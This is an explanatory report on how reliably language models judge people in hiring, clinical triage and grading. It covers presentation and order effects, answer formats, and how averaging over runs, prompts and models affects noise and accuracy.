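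As in the tests for bias, this measure can reveal small shifts that comparing single runs would hide. Running each version several times also shows whether averaging over wordings would remove more variation than averaging over identical runs.

As a control, Chandak and colleagues reversed the meaning of a phrase, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Verdicts changed far more often. Without this control, a model that ignored the patient's wishes would have looked stable.

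These results cover changes to single phrases in carefully edited cases. Real records can differ in every sentence, and they may contain spelling mistakes and copied text. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found similar results in a smaller test. Five leading model families each gave the same moral verdict on both versions of at least nine of the ten reworded scenarios, though ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate.

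### The same applicant in five forms

Changes to the whole document had a much larger effect in a study of hiring. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. The researchers presented each candidate in five forms:

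- a CV with bullet points;
- a longer version that repeated the same facts;
- a version in paragraphs;
- a version in the polished style of AI writing;
- a version with the kind of damage that occurs when software extracts text from a formatted file.

Six open models with at most 8 billion parameters each scored every CV separately against a list of the occupation's skills and tasks, so the order of the candidates could not affect the result. Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of every pair of candidates for the same occupation and checked whether the outcome changed when both CVs took another form.

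| Model | Gave the stronger candidate the higher score | Comparisons that changed with presentation | Agreement between rankings (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% | .755 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% | .630 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% | .732 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% | .590 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% | .682 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% | .762 |

The first column of results, which Chen and Xiao call "validity", is a success rate on invented candidates, not a correlation with job performance. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest success rate, yet 29.6% of its comparisons changed.

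Chen and Xiao call these changes reversals, which probably overstates most of them. By their formula, a comparison also changes when a tie becomes a preference or a preference becomes a tie. The last column of the table suggests that this happened often. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. If all the changes for Llama 3.1 8B had been full reversals, its τ would have been about 1 − 2 × .296 = .41. The reported value is .755, so most of the changes were probably ties that formed or broke.

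About a fifth of the comparisons were also between candidates at the same level, where a tie is the right answer and a small change in either score breaks it. Broken ties still matter to applicants, because the layout of a CV could decide which of two equal candidates gets the last interview.

Some changes must also have corrected mistakes, since the models often failed to give the stronger candidate the higher score. Chen and Xiao treat the share of changes as a measure of instability, not error.

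Two limits make it hard to apply these figures to current hiring systems. Chen and Xiao did not report how often comparisons changed when a model scored the same CV twice, so some of the changes may be ordinary noise between runs. The six models they tested are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a frontier model. The results on clinical dilemmas suggest that a leading model would be more stable, but Chen and Xiao's study does not show by how much.

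Part of the models' poor performance came from the format of the instruction. Developers train chat models on conversations with markers that show who is speaking, and three of the models did better when Chen and Xiao added these markers. Llama 3.1 8B gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs with the markers and in 62% without them. Presentation still affected the results, though. With the markers, the share of comparisons it changed fell by 6 to 8 percentage points in the two Llama models and rose by 9 in Gemma.

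A simple program that matches words in the CV with words in the job requirements was far more stable. Only 4% of its comparisons changed, mainly because the rewritten CVs kept most of the key phrases. But it gave the stronger candidate the higher score in only 49% of pairs, worse than any of the six models.

### When two versions count as the same

*Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be more consistent, ideally so that two inputs with the same meaning produce equivalent outputs. To apply this rule, someone has to decide whether two inputs mean the same thing.

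Software that measures how similar two texts are does not reliably show whether a rewrite has kept the original meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues note that it may rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as very similar. They instead used models that test whether one text logically follows from another, and kept a rewrite only if each version followed from the other. Two language models and a clinician then checked that the diagnosis, symptoms, medication and test results had stayed the same, along with details such as severity and timing. Of 2,000 rewrites, 1,761 passed. About one in eight failed, even though the model that wrote them had strict instructions to preserve the meaning.

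Without such checks, a study may count a correct response to changed facts as instability. This error is not always large. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, only 10 of 114 changed answers came from rewrites that had altered or reversed the clinical question.

A rewrite that preserves every stated fact can still change what a reader may reasonably infer. Clear, well-organised prose is evidence that an applicant would be a good editor, but it is little evidence that they can repair wind turbines. It is also weaker evidence if the applicant may have used AI to write it. Some employers want presentation to count. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) describes a screening system that scores applications on content, structure and language, so a better-organised CV should get a higher score.

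Medical records raise the same difficulty. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, but the clinical term may suggest that a doctor made the diagnosis, while the everyday term may be the patient's own guess. If the source is not recorded, a model is not obviously wrong to give the clinical term more weight.

Chen and Xiao's automatic check confirmed that each CV kept the required facts and gained no new skills. But it might miss smaller shifts that AI polish could easily introduce, such as "helped to run a project" becoming "ran a project". Layout damage from text extraction is the clearest case of an irrelevant change, because the applicant has no part in it. It also had the largest effect on Qwen2.5 7B, the only model for which Chen and Xiao give separate results. Damaged layout changed 47% of comparisons, AI polish 40%, paragraphs 38% and repetition 25%. Badly scrambled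 text could also slow down a human reader, so this effect may not come entirely from a peculiarity of the model.

Rewording an instruction can change the standard of judgment in the same way. Castleman and colleagues originally told the model to abstain if the candidates "are equally qualified". In a version reworded by a model, the condition became whether they "appear equally qualified". Read literally, "appear" sets a lower bar, so the models should have abstained more often, but Claude Sonnet 4's abstention rate on equal candidates fell from 95% to 72%. Other phrases in the prompt changed too, so "appear" may not be the cause, but the result shows how hard it is to predict the effect of a rewording by reading it.

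An employer can list the relevant facts in a prompt, as the designer of a formula does, but the model processes the whole document. Chen and Xiao's models had a list of relevant skills and tasks for every occupation, but their scores still changed with the layout of the CV.

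## The order of candidates and the form of the answer

An employer who has fixed the wording of the instruction and the layout of every CV still has to decide whether to show the model one applicant at a time or several together, and whether to ask for a yes or no, a score or a ranking. Each of these choices can change who gets an interview.

### Why a formula has no order effect between candidates

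A formula calculates each person's score from that person's facts alone. To rank a group, a program scores everyone and sorts the results. An applicant with 70 points ranks ahead of one with 68 regardless of their order in the file, and adding a third applicant with 60 points doesn't change that. File order can affect the ranking only when two people tie and the program keeps them in their original order.

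A language model that reads one person per prompt is also protected from order effects. When a prompt contains several people, their order is part of the text and can affect the answer.

The simplest explanation for an order effect is that the model favours a position, such as the top of the list. It may instead favour a label, such as "A", which usually goes to whoever is at the top. Order may also matter because a standard model processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of the second CV can reflect the first, but not the other way round.

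Labels seem to matter least. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, choose between two similar CVs for jobs in 70 professions. The models chose the first CV in 63.5% of about 30,700 decisions. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and put each label in both positions, they chose Candidate A only 52.3% of the time. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reversed the numbering of long lists of options and also traced the effect mainly to order. The models chose options closer to the top as the lists grew.

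In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested whether order sensitivity comes from a fixed preference for certain positions. They trained a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, on general tasks such as exam questions and sorting customers' requests. Its average accuracy was 10.4 percentage points higher than the share of questions it got right in every order they tried. They then estimated how much the model favoured each position and corrected its answers for this. The correction should have closed the gap if a fixed preference had caused it, but the gap grew to 12.5 points.

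The gap disappeared when they changed the model to process each option with the question but separately from the other options, as if each came first. A version trained this way was as accurate on average as the original. So order affected this model mostly in ways that differed from question to question. But the training data put the correct answer in every position equally often, so the model had little chance to learn a fixed preference for one position, which other models may well have.

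Liu and colleagues also tested ten existing decision models, including JEV, which was almost perfectly repeatable in Ul Haq and colleagues' hiring study. On hard exam questions, each of the ten lost at least 13.5% of its average accuracy when an answer counted only if it was right in every order of the options. Identical runs cannot reveal this weakness because they keep the order the same.

### Favouring the first candidate or the last

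If order had no effect, each CV would win equally often in either position, and the first-listed CV would win 50% of the time overall. Rozado's 63.5% means that a CV's chance of winning was on average 27 percentage points higher when it was listed first than when it was listed second. Swapping the two CVs would therefore have changed the choice in at least 27% of pairs. The CVs were closely matched, so position could affect more choices than it would in an ordinary pool of applicants.

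Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the first CV and one favoured the second. A later study found the opposite tendency in all four of its models. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with 14 job descriptions from India, in fields from software to medicine, and a résumé for each that showed every required qualification. They then removed evidence of one, two or three required qualifications, added one, two or three preferred ones, or did both. Every combination of edits gave 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in all. Experts who compared edited résumés with the originals agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time, so calling one résumé "stronger" than another is reasonable but open to dispute.

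The four models were MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which anyone can download. Each judged every résumé 20 times at temperature zero. In pairs, all four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron chose it 58% more often and DeepSeek 45% more often. When it came first, these two models chose it less than half the time. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was then more likely to win, but the models could also declare a tie, so ties may account for some of the times they didn't choose the stronger one.

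The models also picked one résumé from lists of four, presented in all 24 possible orders. They chose the strongest résumé most often overall. They were most likely to choose it when it was listed last, and less likely the nearer it was to the top.

Neither study explains why the direction differs. The two studies used different models and prompts, and only Roy and colleagues' pairs had an intended winner. An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that the first applicant always has an advantage, and has to test the model and prompt it will use.

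Order effects look smaller in leading models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two downloadable models on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. When a model ranked four people of varying quality, the person listed first gained an average of 0.11 places (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to about one first-listed person in nine moving up one place. The researchers switched off written reasoning wherever the provider allowed it, and the effect might be smaller with it on.

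### Yes or no, five grades or a hundred points

Roy and colleagues asked about the same résumés in six ways. Besides the pairs and lists, they asked for a yes-or-no shortlisting decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and a rubric with each qualification marked present, absent or unclear.

The table shows how often three of these answers moved in the right direction after the largest edits. Each percentage is the share of the 14 jobs for which the average over 20 runs fell after the removals or rose after the additions.

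| Model | Three required removed: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 | Three preferred added: yes/no | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% | 14% | 21% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% | 29% | 71% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% | 0% | 14% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 29% | 100% |

The 0–100 score picked up the most differences, but the comparison favours it because any change in the average counts, even a tenth of a point, and a fine scale rarely gives the same average twice. If scores drifted at random, about half would move in the right direction. Nemotron's 64% after the additions (9 of 14 jobs) is not far above half.

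The low yes-or-no figures after additions are not necessarily mistakes either. The original résumés already met every requirement, and if a model shortlists a résumé in all 20 runs, an addition can't make it do so more often.

It is harder to excuse a yes-or-no verdict that stays the same when a résumé loses required qualifications. Removing three of them made Nemotron's verdict less favourable in only 2 of 14 jobs. For a software engineering job, the same removals lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but MiniMax still shortlisted the weakened résumé every time.

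An employer who asks for scores still has to choose a cutoff, and the one that best reproduces a model's own yes-or-no decisions varies between models. Roy and colleagues found that it was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. Even with the best cutoff, DeepSeek's scores matched its decisions only 78% of the time, with shortlisted and rejected résumés weighted equally, so the result for some applicants depended on whether the model was asked for a score or a decision.

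With the rubric, all four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but they detected missing ones at rates from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek.

A finer scale also leaves more room for noise, as Young and Matthews's pain ratings showed. The extra detail is useful if ratings vary more between people than between runs.

### Rating people separately or ranking them together

Comparing people side by side can make a tiny preference decisive. In Rozado's pairs, the models chose the CV with a woman's name 56.9% of the time, although each CV appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, those with women's names scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher. The same very small bonus could produce both results, because it is enough to decide between two almost equal CVs but hardly moves a score.

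The evaluation method can also change which group ranks lowest. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés that still hinted at ethnicity and gender. Indian candidates ranked lowest when models compared résumés directly, and Malay women ranked lowest when models scored résumés and drew up a shortlist. The broad order was similar under both methods, with Chinese and Caucasian candidates near the top.

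A larger reversal appeared in FairFund-Bench, a 2026 test by Martin Lukk that used requests for charitable aid. Models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests together. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and triage. They fixed their main test in advance, gave the same profiles different names, and asked models for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four.

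The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. The data were precise enough in hiring, but not in lending or triage, to rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as the biggest in FairFund-Bench.

Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by an estimated 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of a name, though the difference is too uncertain to say which effect is larger. Still, an audit that always listed one group first could mistake an order effect for discrimination, or miss real discrimination that the order effect masked.

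Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties. When four applications were identical except for the name, or for a detail such as a hobby, all five models tied them every time. A prompt that demanded a strict ranking would have forced an arbitrary choice, which could then have depended on the order of the applications. Allowing ties does not always prevent order effects, since Roy and colleagues allowed them in pairwise comparisons and still found strong order effects.

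### A third candidate who should not matter

When a model compares people, its judgment of one person can also depend on who else is in the group. In an early test, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose a nurse for a job that needed two kinds of experience. The prompt described both kinds as equally important.

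| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Equal-weight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years | 9 |
| B | 6 years | 3 years | 9 |
| C | 2 years | 5 years | 7 |

C is worse than A on both criteria but better than B on patient care. A formula with equal weights gives A and B the same score, 9, whether or not C applies. But both models became more likely to choose A once C was on the list. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have found it in human recruiters too. The effect appeared in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of the six for GPT-4.

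Valkanova and Yordanov pooled the answers from all six orders of the three candidates, so order cannot explain the result. For GPT-4, they collected 100 answers in each order. Adding a warning that explained the effect and gave an example did not reliably reduce it. With GPT-4, the warning reduced the effect in some occupations and slightly increased it in others.

An applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, slightly weaker CV under another name. It could also happen by accident if an employer's database still holds an applicant's old CV. Both models date from 2023 and each candidate was described by little more than two numbers, so it is unclear how large the effect is in current models reading full CVs. The redesigned decision model that Liu and colleagues built might also show the effect. Its options can't influence one another directly, but its final comparison still draws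 on all of them, so a third option could change how the other two compare.

### The order of answer options and of facts

When a model judges one person at a time, candidate order is no longer a factor, but the order of the permitted answers still is. A triage prompt, for example, might list "urgent" before or after "routine". The broadest recent measurements of the effect of answer order use exam questions, where the correct answer is known. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through positions A to D on about 14,000 questions and recorded the gap between each model's best and worst positions.

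| Model | Answers at once | Reasons step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 points | 2.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Reasoning before answering helped most models, and Li and colleagues describe models trained to reason at length as nearly immune. The gaps were often larger in other languages. In Chinese, for example, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points. Examples in the prompt could also create a bias. When Li and colleagues added five worked questions, the smallest model's gap grew from 15.3 to 56.9 points.

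These gaps show only whether a model favours a position across all questions, so changes to individual answers can cancel out. Liu and colleagues' measure detects those changes, and it shows much more risk with long lists than with short ones. OpenAI's decision model lost 2.2% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 55.8% with 151. Part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, and an answer had to be correct in all of them. A hospital choosing among five triage levels is much closer to the 4-option case than one choosing among hundreds of diagnosis codes.

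Valkanova and Yordanov's results hint that the order of facts within one record also matters. Their nurses A and B have mirror-image experience, so a model that follows the instruction to weigh both kinds equally should choose each half the time. In a few occupations, the models favored one candidate even without C. One explanation the researchers suggest is that they always listed the two qualifications in the same order, though the models may have valued one qualification more than the other.

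The closest evidence on long records comes from a test in which Li and colleagues hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and varied that document's position. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 points between the best and worst positions, or about 10 questions out of 500, and the smallest model's differed by 6.8 points. Finding one fact is easier than weighing many, so a judgment about a patient could depend more on order than accuracy did in this test.

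### What swapping the order can fix

When a model compares two candidates, the usual remedy for order effects is to ask twice, swapping the order the second time. The employer can then either accept a verdict only if both answers agree, or average the two.

Averaging the scores from both orders works well against a constant preference for a position. Suppose a model adds 5 points to whoever comes first, and applicants X and Y deserve 70 and 68. With X first, the scores are 75 and 68, so X wins. With Y first, they are 70 and 73, so Y wins. The averages are 72.5 and 70.5, which restores the true difference of 2 points. Under the agreement rule, the pair gets no verdict because the two orders produce different winners, and a person or another procedure has to decide.

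Most models give a choice instead of a score, and the choice can vary from run to run. The table shows the results of the agreement rule in four invented cases, each with one independent run per candidate order.

| Case | X wins when first | X wins when second | Both runs choose X | Both choose Y | Runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference for X | 100% | 90% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Mild preference for X, strong position effect | 90% | 30% | 27% | 7% | 66% |
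| Position effect only | 90% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| No preference at all | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The rule catches most of the verdicts that come from position alone, but only half of true ties, because two runs with no preference agree half the time by luck. The employer then gets a random verdict that looks confident. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders would show a tie at 50%, but if the provider does not reveal them, estimating them takes many runs in each order.

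Swapping is also less useful when the effect of order differs from pair to pair. Reading about X's long career first might make Y's look short, while reading about Y first might draw attention to a skill that X lacks. Averaging the results from both orders removes the dependence on which came first, but the average is a compromise between two different judgments and isn't necessarily better than either.

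Larger groups have too many possible orders to try them all: 24 for four people and more than 3.6 million for ten. Liu and colleagues instead averaged their model's answers over a few random orders. Averaging over two orders reduced the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every order from 10.4 to 7.0 points, four reduced it to 5.0, and eight to 3.5. On questions with ten options, rotating the list so that every option occupies every place once did slightly worse than eight random orders. In a rotated list, each option still usually follows the same one.

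When a model ranks a large group by comparing two people at a time, it may also choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which no set of scores could produce. If it chose at random, a quarter of all groups of three would form such a circle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, found circles when three small models compared pairs of homeless households in St. Louis and pairs of emergency patients to decide who should have priority. The rank of someone in a circle depends partly on how the software resolves the contradiction.

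Pokharel and colleagues put each pair in a random order but asked about it only once. Position effects could therefore have produced some of the circles, and the study does not show how many would remain if each pair were also judged in the reverse order. It does show that a model that produces few circles may not give a stable ranking. The Llama model produced the fewest circles on all four datasets, but the Qwen model's rankings agreed most closely when the researchers repeated the process with a different sample of pairs.

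Comparing 50 applicants in every possible pair, in both orders, takes 2,450 prompts. Scoring them one at a time takes 50, so an employer could score every applicant 49 times with the same number of prompts. Individual scoring also rules out order effects between candidates and circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

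## Averaging over runs, prompts and models

An employer who scores applicants one at a time can score each one several times and average the results. Averaging the ratings of Goldberg's psychologists partly cancelled their errors, and averaging a language model's answers can partly cancel its errors too. How much noise averaging removes depends on whether only the random draws change between answers, or the prompt and model change too.

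### Repeated runs of one prompt

If the noise in each run is independent and has variance s², the noise in the average of n runs has variance s² ÷ n. Its standard deviation falls with the square root of n, so four runs halve it and a hundred runs cut it to a tenth. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) confirmed this with 5,000 runs of a model on a single image. The researchers settled on 50 runs per image because the curve of noise against number of runs is almost flat from there. But there is no natural stopping point, since going from 50 to 200 runs would halve the noise again.

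The Spearman–Brown formula shows what averaging does to reliability. If a single run has reliability r, averaging leaves the steady part's share of the variance, r, alone and shrinks the noise from 1 − r to (1 − r) ÷ n, so

reliability of the average = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ n) = n·r ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·r)

The table applies the formula to five runs. The last two columns use the attenuation formula and the earlier formula for changed verdicts, with the cutoff in the middle of the distribution.

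| Reliability of one run | Reliability of five averaged | Share of noise-free validity kept | Verdicts that change on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .83 | 71% → 91% | 33% → 19% |
| .80 | .95 | 89% → 98% | 20% → 10% |
| .95 | .99 | 97% → 99% | 10% → 5% |

For a model that is already consistent, averaging hardly improves accuracy, but it still halves the number of people whose verdict depends on chance.

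### One prompt many times or many prompts once

All of this assumes that noise arises only between identical runs. Suppose instead that a model's scores for one person have a variance of 16 squared points between runs of the same prompt, and that equivalent wordings add another 9.

| Calls to the model | Noise variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one prompt | 9 + 16 = 25 | 5 points |
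| Five runs of one prompt | 9 + 16 ÷ 5 = 12.2 | 3.5 points |
| One run of each of five prompts | 9 ÷ 5 + 16 ÷ 5 = 5 | 2.2 points |
| Endless runs of one prompt | 9 | 3 points |

Averaging five calls with five different prompts leaves less variance than averaging any number of calls with one prompt. Repeating a prompt averages out the random variation between runs, but not the effect of the prompt's wording. With V prompts and R runs of each, the remaining variance is 9 ÷ V + 16 ÷ (V × R). For a fixed number of calls, the second term is the same however the employer divides them, so the variance is lowest when every call uses a different prompt.

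That holds only if the prompts are equally good. The nine prompts that Franc and colleagues tested on disaster casualties ranged in accuracy from 47% to 72%. An average that included the worst of them could easily be less accurate than the best one alone.

The effect of a prompt's wording on a decision also depends on whether it shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If one wording adds 3 points to every applicant's score, the ranking stays the same, and an employer who interviews the top ten will choose the same ten people. But if the employer uses a fixed cutoff of 70, an applicant who had 68 points now passes with 71. A wording that adds 3 points for people with long careers and subtracts 3 for recent graduates can also change the ranking.

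A shared shift is easy to correct. The employer can run the new prompt on past applications, see how far the average moved, and move the cutoff by the same amount. Only averaging over several prompts reduces an effect that differs from person to person. If the whole prompt variance of 9 in the example were shared and the employer only wanted a ranking, five runs of one prompt would leave noise of 1.8 points instead of 3.5.

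Statisticians calculate two kinds of reliability, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both for averages over several models and prompts. Relative reliability ignores shifts that change everyone's score by the same amount, so it suits rankings. Absolute reliability counts those shifts as error, so it suits decisions with a fixed cutoff.

When the model changes, the scores can shift a lot even if the ranking barely does. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), 34 models rated 12 invented people three times each. Rankings correlated at .95 on average between pairs of models, but the models used the rating scale differently, so one cutoff would not have suited them all. The profiles were designed to fall into three different tiers, which makes them easier to rank than a pool of similar applicants.

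### Choosing the numbers from a pilot

An employer can estimate these variances with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological tests. In a pilot, every model judges every person with every prompt at least twice. A statistical model then splits the variance of the scores into parts for people, prompts, models, their combinations and repeated runs. The employer can predict how noisy a proposed design would be by dividing each error variance by the number of prompts, models or runs in that design.

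The repetition matters because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a pilot with one run per combination cannot separate random noise from a model's lasting reaction to a particular case. The number of people matters too, because runs on the same patient resemble each other, so ten runs on each of 50 patients give less information than one run on each of 500. If runs on the same patient correlate at .8, treating the 500 runs as 500 patients would make the error margins about 2.9 times too narrow, according to a formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code-writing tests.

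*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the method to people. The assessment is meant to measure differences between student writers, while the choice of writing task and the choice of rater, human or model, are sources of error. A student might have done better on a different task, and rerunning the model on the same essay can't reveal that.

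*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a pilot in which three models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 44% of the error variance, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but take nine times as many model calls. Using five prompts and eight runs with the three judges would cut it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many calls as one judge and one prompt.

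Reruns are more useful to a hospital making a decision about one patient than they were in the pilot. The pilot was designed to estimate an average over 141 answers, in which the noise of single runs mostly cancels out. A decision about one patient has no other cases to cancel its noise.

Two studies of how models talk about brands illustrate the method's pitfalls, though neither examined judgments of people. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) counted the brands that models named in their answers. With 250 different questions, one run had a reliability of .80 and the average of five had .95, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. With five versions of a single question put to Gemini, the average of five runs reached only .27. An estimated 56 runs would be needed to reach .80, but the data were compatible with anything from 19 runs to no finite number being enough. The second case was not necessarily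 noisier, because five versions of one question should have similar true answers, which leaves few real differences to detect. For the same reason, a pilot on very varied patients will underestimate the number of runs needed to tell similar patients apart.

In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) scored 12,933 answers about 20 brands for how positive they were. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variance in scores, but only 5.1% without the English answers. One unusual condition can therefore dominate a pilot's results. The simplest check is to leave out each prompt or model in turn and see whether the conclusion still holds.

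### Majority votes

With a yes-or-no verdict, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency when the model reasons in writing before each answer. If each run gives yes with probability p, the majority of five runs is yes with probability

P = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1−p) + 10p³(1−p)²

Two separate votes then disagree with probability 2P(1−P). For p = .9, P is .991 and the disagreement rate falls from 18% to 2%.

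| Chance of yes in one run | One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .90 | 18% | 5% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| .70 | 42% | 34% | 27% | 3% |
| .55 | 50% | 49% | 48% | 42% |
| .50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting quickly settles cases that were already fairly clear, but it is slow for close cases and does nothing for someone whose chance is exactly .5.

A majority vote over several runs can also reach a different verdict from a run at temperature zero. The model shortlisted the invented applicant with the employment gap in 58% of ordinary runs, though it would probably always reject the applicant at temperature zero. A majority vote over five runs would shortlist the applicant 65% of the time, and one over about 100 runs would do so 95% of the time. The results can differ because a vote favors the model's most frequent verdict, while a run at temperature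 zero picks the most probable word at each step.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested majority voting on their sixteen invented emergency patients. They split the ten runs on each patient into groups, took the majority in each group, and checked how often two groups disagreed. The groups shared no runs, because shared runs would have made them agree more. Disagreement fell from 8.7% with single runs to 6.3% with groups of three and 5.3% with groups of five. The reduction with groups of five was 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%).

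The gain is modest because most of the disagreement came from close cases. Of the 21 combinations of patient and decision on which the runs differed, 11 had a yes rate between 30% and 70%. A simulation that assumed only independent random draws predicted 4.8% disagreement after five votes, close to the actual figure. Without the vaguely worded question about controlled substances, the reduction was 53%. In the four models that ran on a laptop, it ranged from 8% to 47%, whereas setting the temperature to zero removed at least 89% of the noise in each. Voting also requires more calls, with five votes on one patient taking 25 instead of 5.

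### Whether averaging improves accuracy

For a yes-or-no question, taking a majority vote over several runs strengthens the model's existing tendency, whether right or wrong. If 60% of runs on a patient are right, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, but if 40% are right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore raises overall accuracy only if the gains on patients the model usually gets right exceed the losses on patients it usually gets wrong.

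The benefit of taking a majority vote over repeated runs varies by model. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, a study of 94 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 49% correctly on its first attempt and 55% by a majority vote of ten runs, a gain of six cases. Another ten runs brought no further improvement. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemini, the most accurate of these three, went from 70 correct cases to 68.

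Pooling different models has a better record. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, groups of models were usually at least as accurate as their best member. The group of all five models was more likely than any single model to include the right diagnosis in its top five suggestions, but it only matched the best model on the single most likely diagnosis. Pooling still helps an employer or hospital that doesn't know which model is best, because it avoids the risk of relying on the worst one alone. Groups that mixed physicians and models were the most accurate, because physicians and models made different mistakes.

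Voting across models also helped on real medical records. In *Zero-Shot Classification of Postoperative Complications From Real-World Discharge Letters*, models graded the severity of complications after liver surgery. A vote among all the models matched the experts' exact grade in 79.4% of cases, more often than any single model did. Grading complications is closer to coding a record than to predicting an outcome, but *Mortality prediction for ICU patients with mental disorders using large language models* reports that voting among specially trained models also improved predictions of which intensive-care patients would die.

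Averaging can't make up for individual scores that have little validity. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) averaged three runs per student essay and compared the results with human marks on each criterion. Only one correlation was significant, at .27 for Claude 3.5's ratings of originality. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), averaging across models seemed to bring the scores slightly closer to the reviewers', but the gain was too small to be significant. The models' scores correlated at .34 with each other and at .22 with the reviewers'. Human marks and reviews are noisy too, which lowers these correlations, but the models' scores evidently had something in common that the reviewers' scores did not share.

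### Errors that models share

The 1/n rule fails when errors are correlated. If n models have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors correlates at ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the equivalent number of independent judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·ρ), which cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

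The best evidence on judgments of people comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, labelled 450 of the pairs by hand, and measured each model's error as the gap between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about .65. At that correlation, averaging five models reduces error as much as averaging 1.4 independent ones, and this equivalent number never exceeds 1.54, however many models are averaged. Averaging five would reduce the typical error by 15%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent.

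Choosing more accurate models makes this worse, because the more accurate two models were, the more their errors had in common, even when the models came from different companies. On a large set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

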